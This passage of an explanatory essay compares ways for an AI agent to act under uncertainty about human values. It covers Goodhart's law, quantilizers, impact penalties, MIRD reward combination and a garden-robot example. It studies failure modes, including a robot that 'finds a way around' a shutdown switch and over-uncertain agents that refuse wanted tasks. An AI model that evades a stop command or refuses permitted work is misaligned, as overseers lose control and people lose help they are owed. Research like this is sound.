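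Demski also questions the prior. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning require one of the hypotheses to be true. If none is, an agent can keep overrating the plans it rates highest, however much it observes. Suppose plans that it rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner, which corrects any consistent gap between its estimates and the results, would lower its estimates for such plans. But it needs a record of results, which an agent considering a drastic plan for the first time doesn't have.

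In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, studied cases in which the agent knows the exact distribution of the proxy's errors. They found that an agent which corrects for those errors doesn't suffer from Goodhart's law. For example, suppose the true values of plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 for 90% of plans and 20 for the rest. A plan with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected true value of about 1.55. A plan that scores 10 has an expected true value of only 0.02, because such a high score almost certainly comes from a large error. The agent therefore prefers the plan that scores 2.

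If the agent wrongly believes that every error has a standard deviation of 0.5, it expects the plan that scores 10 to have a true value of 8, and chooses that plan. The team concluded that an agent with approximate beliefs is again maximizing a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to those beliefs too. Giving the agent beliefs about the errors in its beliefs only moves the problem to the new beliefs. The team was still testing softer forms of optimization as an alternative.

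Knowing that proxies fail under optimization pressure also isn't enough to make an agent cautious. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* suggests adding the assumption that some default policy beats any policy that scores too high on the proxy. The commenter concedes that this may just be a complicated way to specify a satisficer, an agent that settles for "good enough".

*Detect Goodhart and shut down* compares the problem to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data in a way that doesn't carry over to new cases. A common defence is to hold back some of the data as a check. The robot could plan its route using half of what it knows about its owner's wishes, score the route on the other half, and stop if the two scores differ widely. This could catch a plan that exploits an error in one half, but it would miss the plants if neither half mentions them.

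*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an assistance game has no true utility function to find if some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. On this view, an agent that is uncertain about human preferences is still optimizing against a fixed model of them. A quantilizer depends less on such a model because its bound holds separately for every nonnegative cost function, even if the costs can't be added together.

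### When two sources disagree

An agent can sometimes tell that one of its beliefs must be wrong. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A method for learning her preferences will confidently infer that she prefers toast if it uses her words, and cake if it uses her choices.

Multiplying the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule requires for independent evidence, can give absurd results. Suppose one source puts the value of the shortcut at +10 and the other at −50, each with a standard deviation of 1. The combined estimate is −20, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The robot is then more confident in −20 than either source is in its own estimate, even though both sources rule out −20.

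Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) retreats to a broader distribution. It draws each candidate reward function as follows:

1. It picks a random proportion, such as 30%.
2. It simulates a set of runs in which each run has a 30% chance of following the reward function from one source and a 70% chance of following the other.
3. It finds the single reward function that best explains the whole set.

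Optimizing any reward function drawn this way produces a mixture of the behaviours the two sources recommend, so the agent's true reward can't be lower than it would get by following the worse source. This guarantee is weak if one source is terrible, and it gives no protection if both make the same mistake.

A variant called MIRD-IF allows for errors in individual features. It builds every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, and mixes the behaviour they produce. This makes the distribution more likely to include the true reward function, but the agent also has to account for more possible reward functions.

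The researchers measured the trade-off in their simulated kitchen, where making dough allows cake or toast but rules out pasta. In one test, one source gave cake a reward of 3, the other gave toast 3, and both gave pasta 1. In another, both sources favoured cake, though one only weakly. The table covers four of the seven distributions they compared and shows what an agent did when it planned with each.

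| Distribution | Sources disagree about cake and toast | Sources agree on cake |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two reward functions | Made cake or toast | Made cake |
| A bell curve around their average | Kept the flour | Didn't make cake |
| MIRD | Made dough | Made cake |
| MIRD-IF | Kept the flour | Made cake |

Neither result in the disagreement test is correct in every case. Making dough is useful progress if one source is right about everything, but a mistake if each source is wrong about its favourite. An agent can't both make progress where its sources agree and allow for the possibility that both are wrong.

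The bell curve left the agent so uncertain that it refused to make cake, although both sources indicated that Alice wanted it. Cake had a mean reward of about 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that she dislikes it.

These results come from a toy problem with five random seeds. In every case, the agent also used a penalty for destroying options. The distribution determined which options it tried to preserve, and the penalty made it stop before destroying them, so the experiment doesn't show that either one alone caused the caution.

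In the garden example, conflicting evidence could make an overconfident robot ask. Suppose the owner's written reward function ignores the plants, but she always walks around the patch. If the robot weights both sources equally, *p* rises to about 0.5, and asking is worth 5.5, compared with 3 for the detour. If she never goes near the patch, the robot has only the reward function as evidence and takes the shortcut.

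### What conservative rules assume

Defenders of objective uncertainty can point out that conservative rules also depend on a designer's judgement. The fixed penalty, for example, must be scaled to the task rewards. If a designer doubles all the rewards but forgets to change the penalty of 8, the shortcut scores 12 and the detour 6, so the robot crosses the patch.

| Method | What the designer has to get right | What an error can cause |
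|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with the option to ask | The prior and the model of how the human behaves | The robot is confidently wrong and doesn't ask |
| Worst case over a reward set | The reward set and the reference point | The robot ignores a missing harm or clings to a harmful habit |
| Quantilizer | The base distribution and the fraction *q* | The robot repeats a common human mistake more often |
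| Impact penalty | The scale, the baseline and the description of the world | The robot accepts the damage or never finishes its task |
| Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations | The measure of similarity and the choice of mentor | The robot treats roses as weeds or copies a careless mentor |
| Forced obedience to a stop command | The shutdown module and the robot's incentive to leave it alone | The robot finds a way around the switch |

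Lasting caution also makes a robot less useful. Suppose it makes 100 deliveries for one owner, with *p* at 0.1. A robot that asks once, which lowers its total by 1, and then follows the answer has an expected total of 929. A robot that always takes the detour gets 300, and there is a 90% chance that it spends all 100 trips protecting plants that nobody values.

The robot that asks once won't know if the owner later plants roses. It can keep asking if its model allows for changes of mind. If it thinks there is a 0.1% chance each day that she has started to value what grows there, *p* passes 1/53 after about 19 days without news, and the robot asks again. This keeps its uncertainty from running out, but only if the designer has included changes of mind in the model and estimated their rate reasonably well.

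Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. A designer can count how often human drivers cross the patch, and those drivers' habits may protect things that nobody thought to list. She can also survey owners to estimate *p*, but only for harms she has thought to ask about. If no person has done the task before, she has no human habits to sample and has to rely on a prior, a penalty or the ability to stop the machine.
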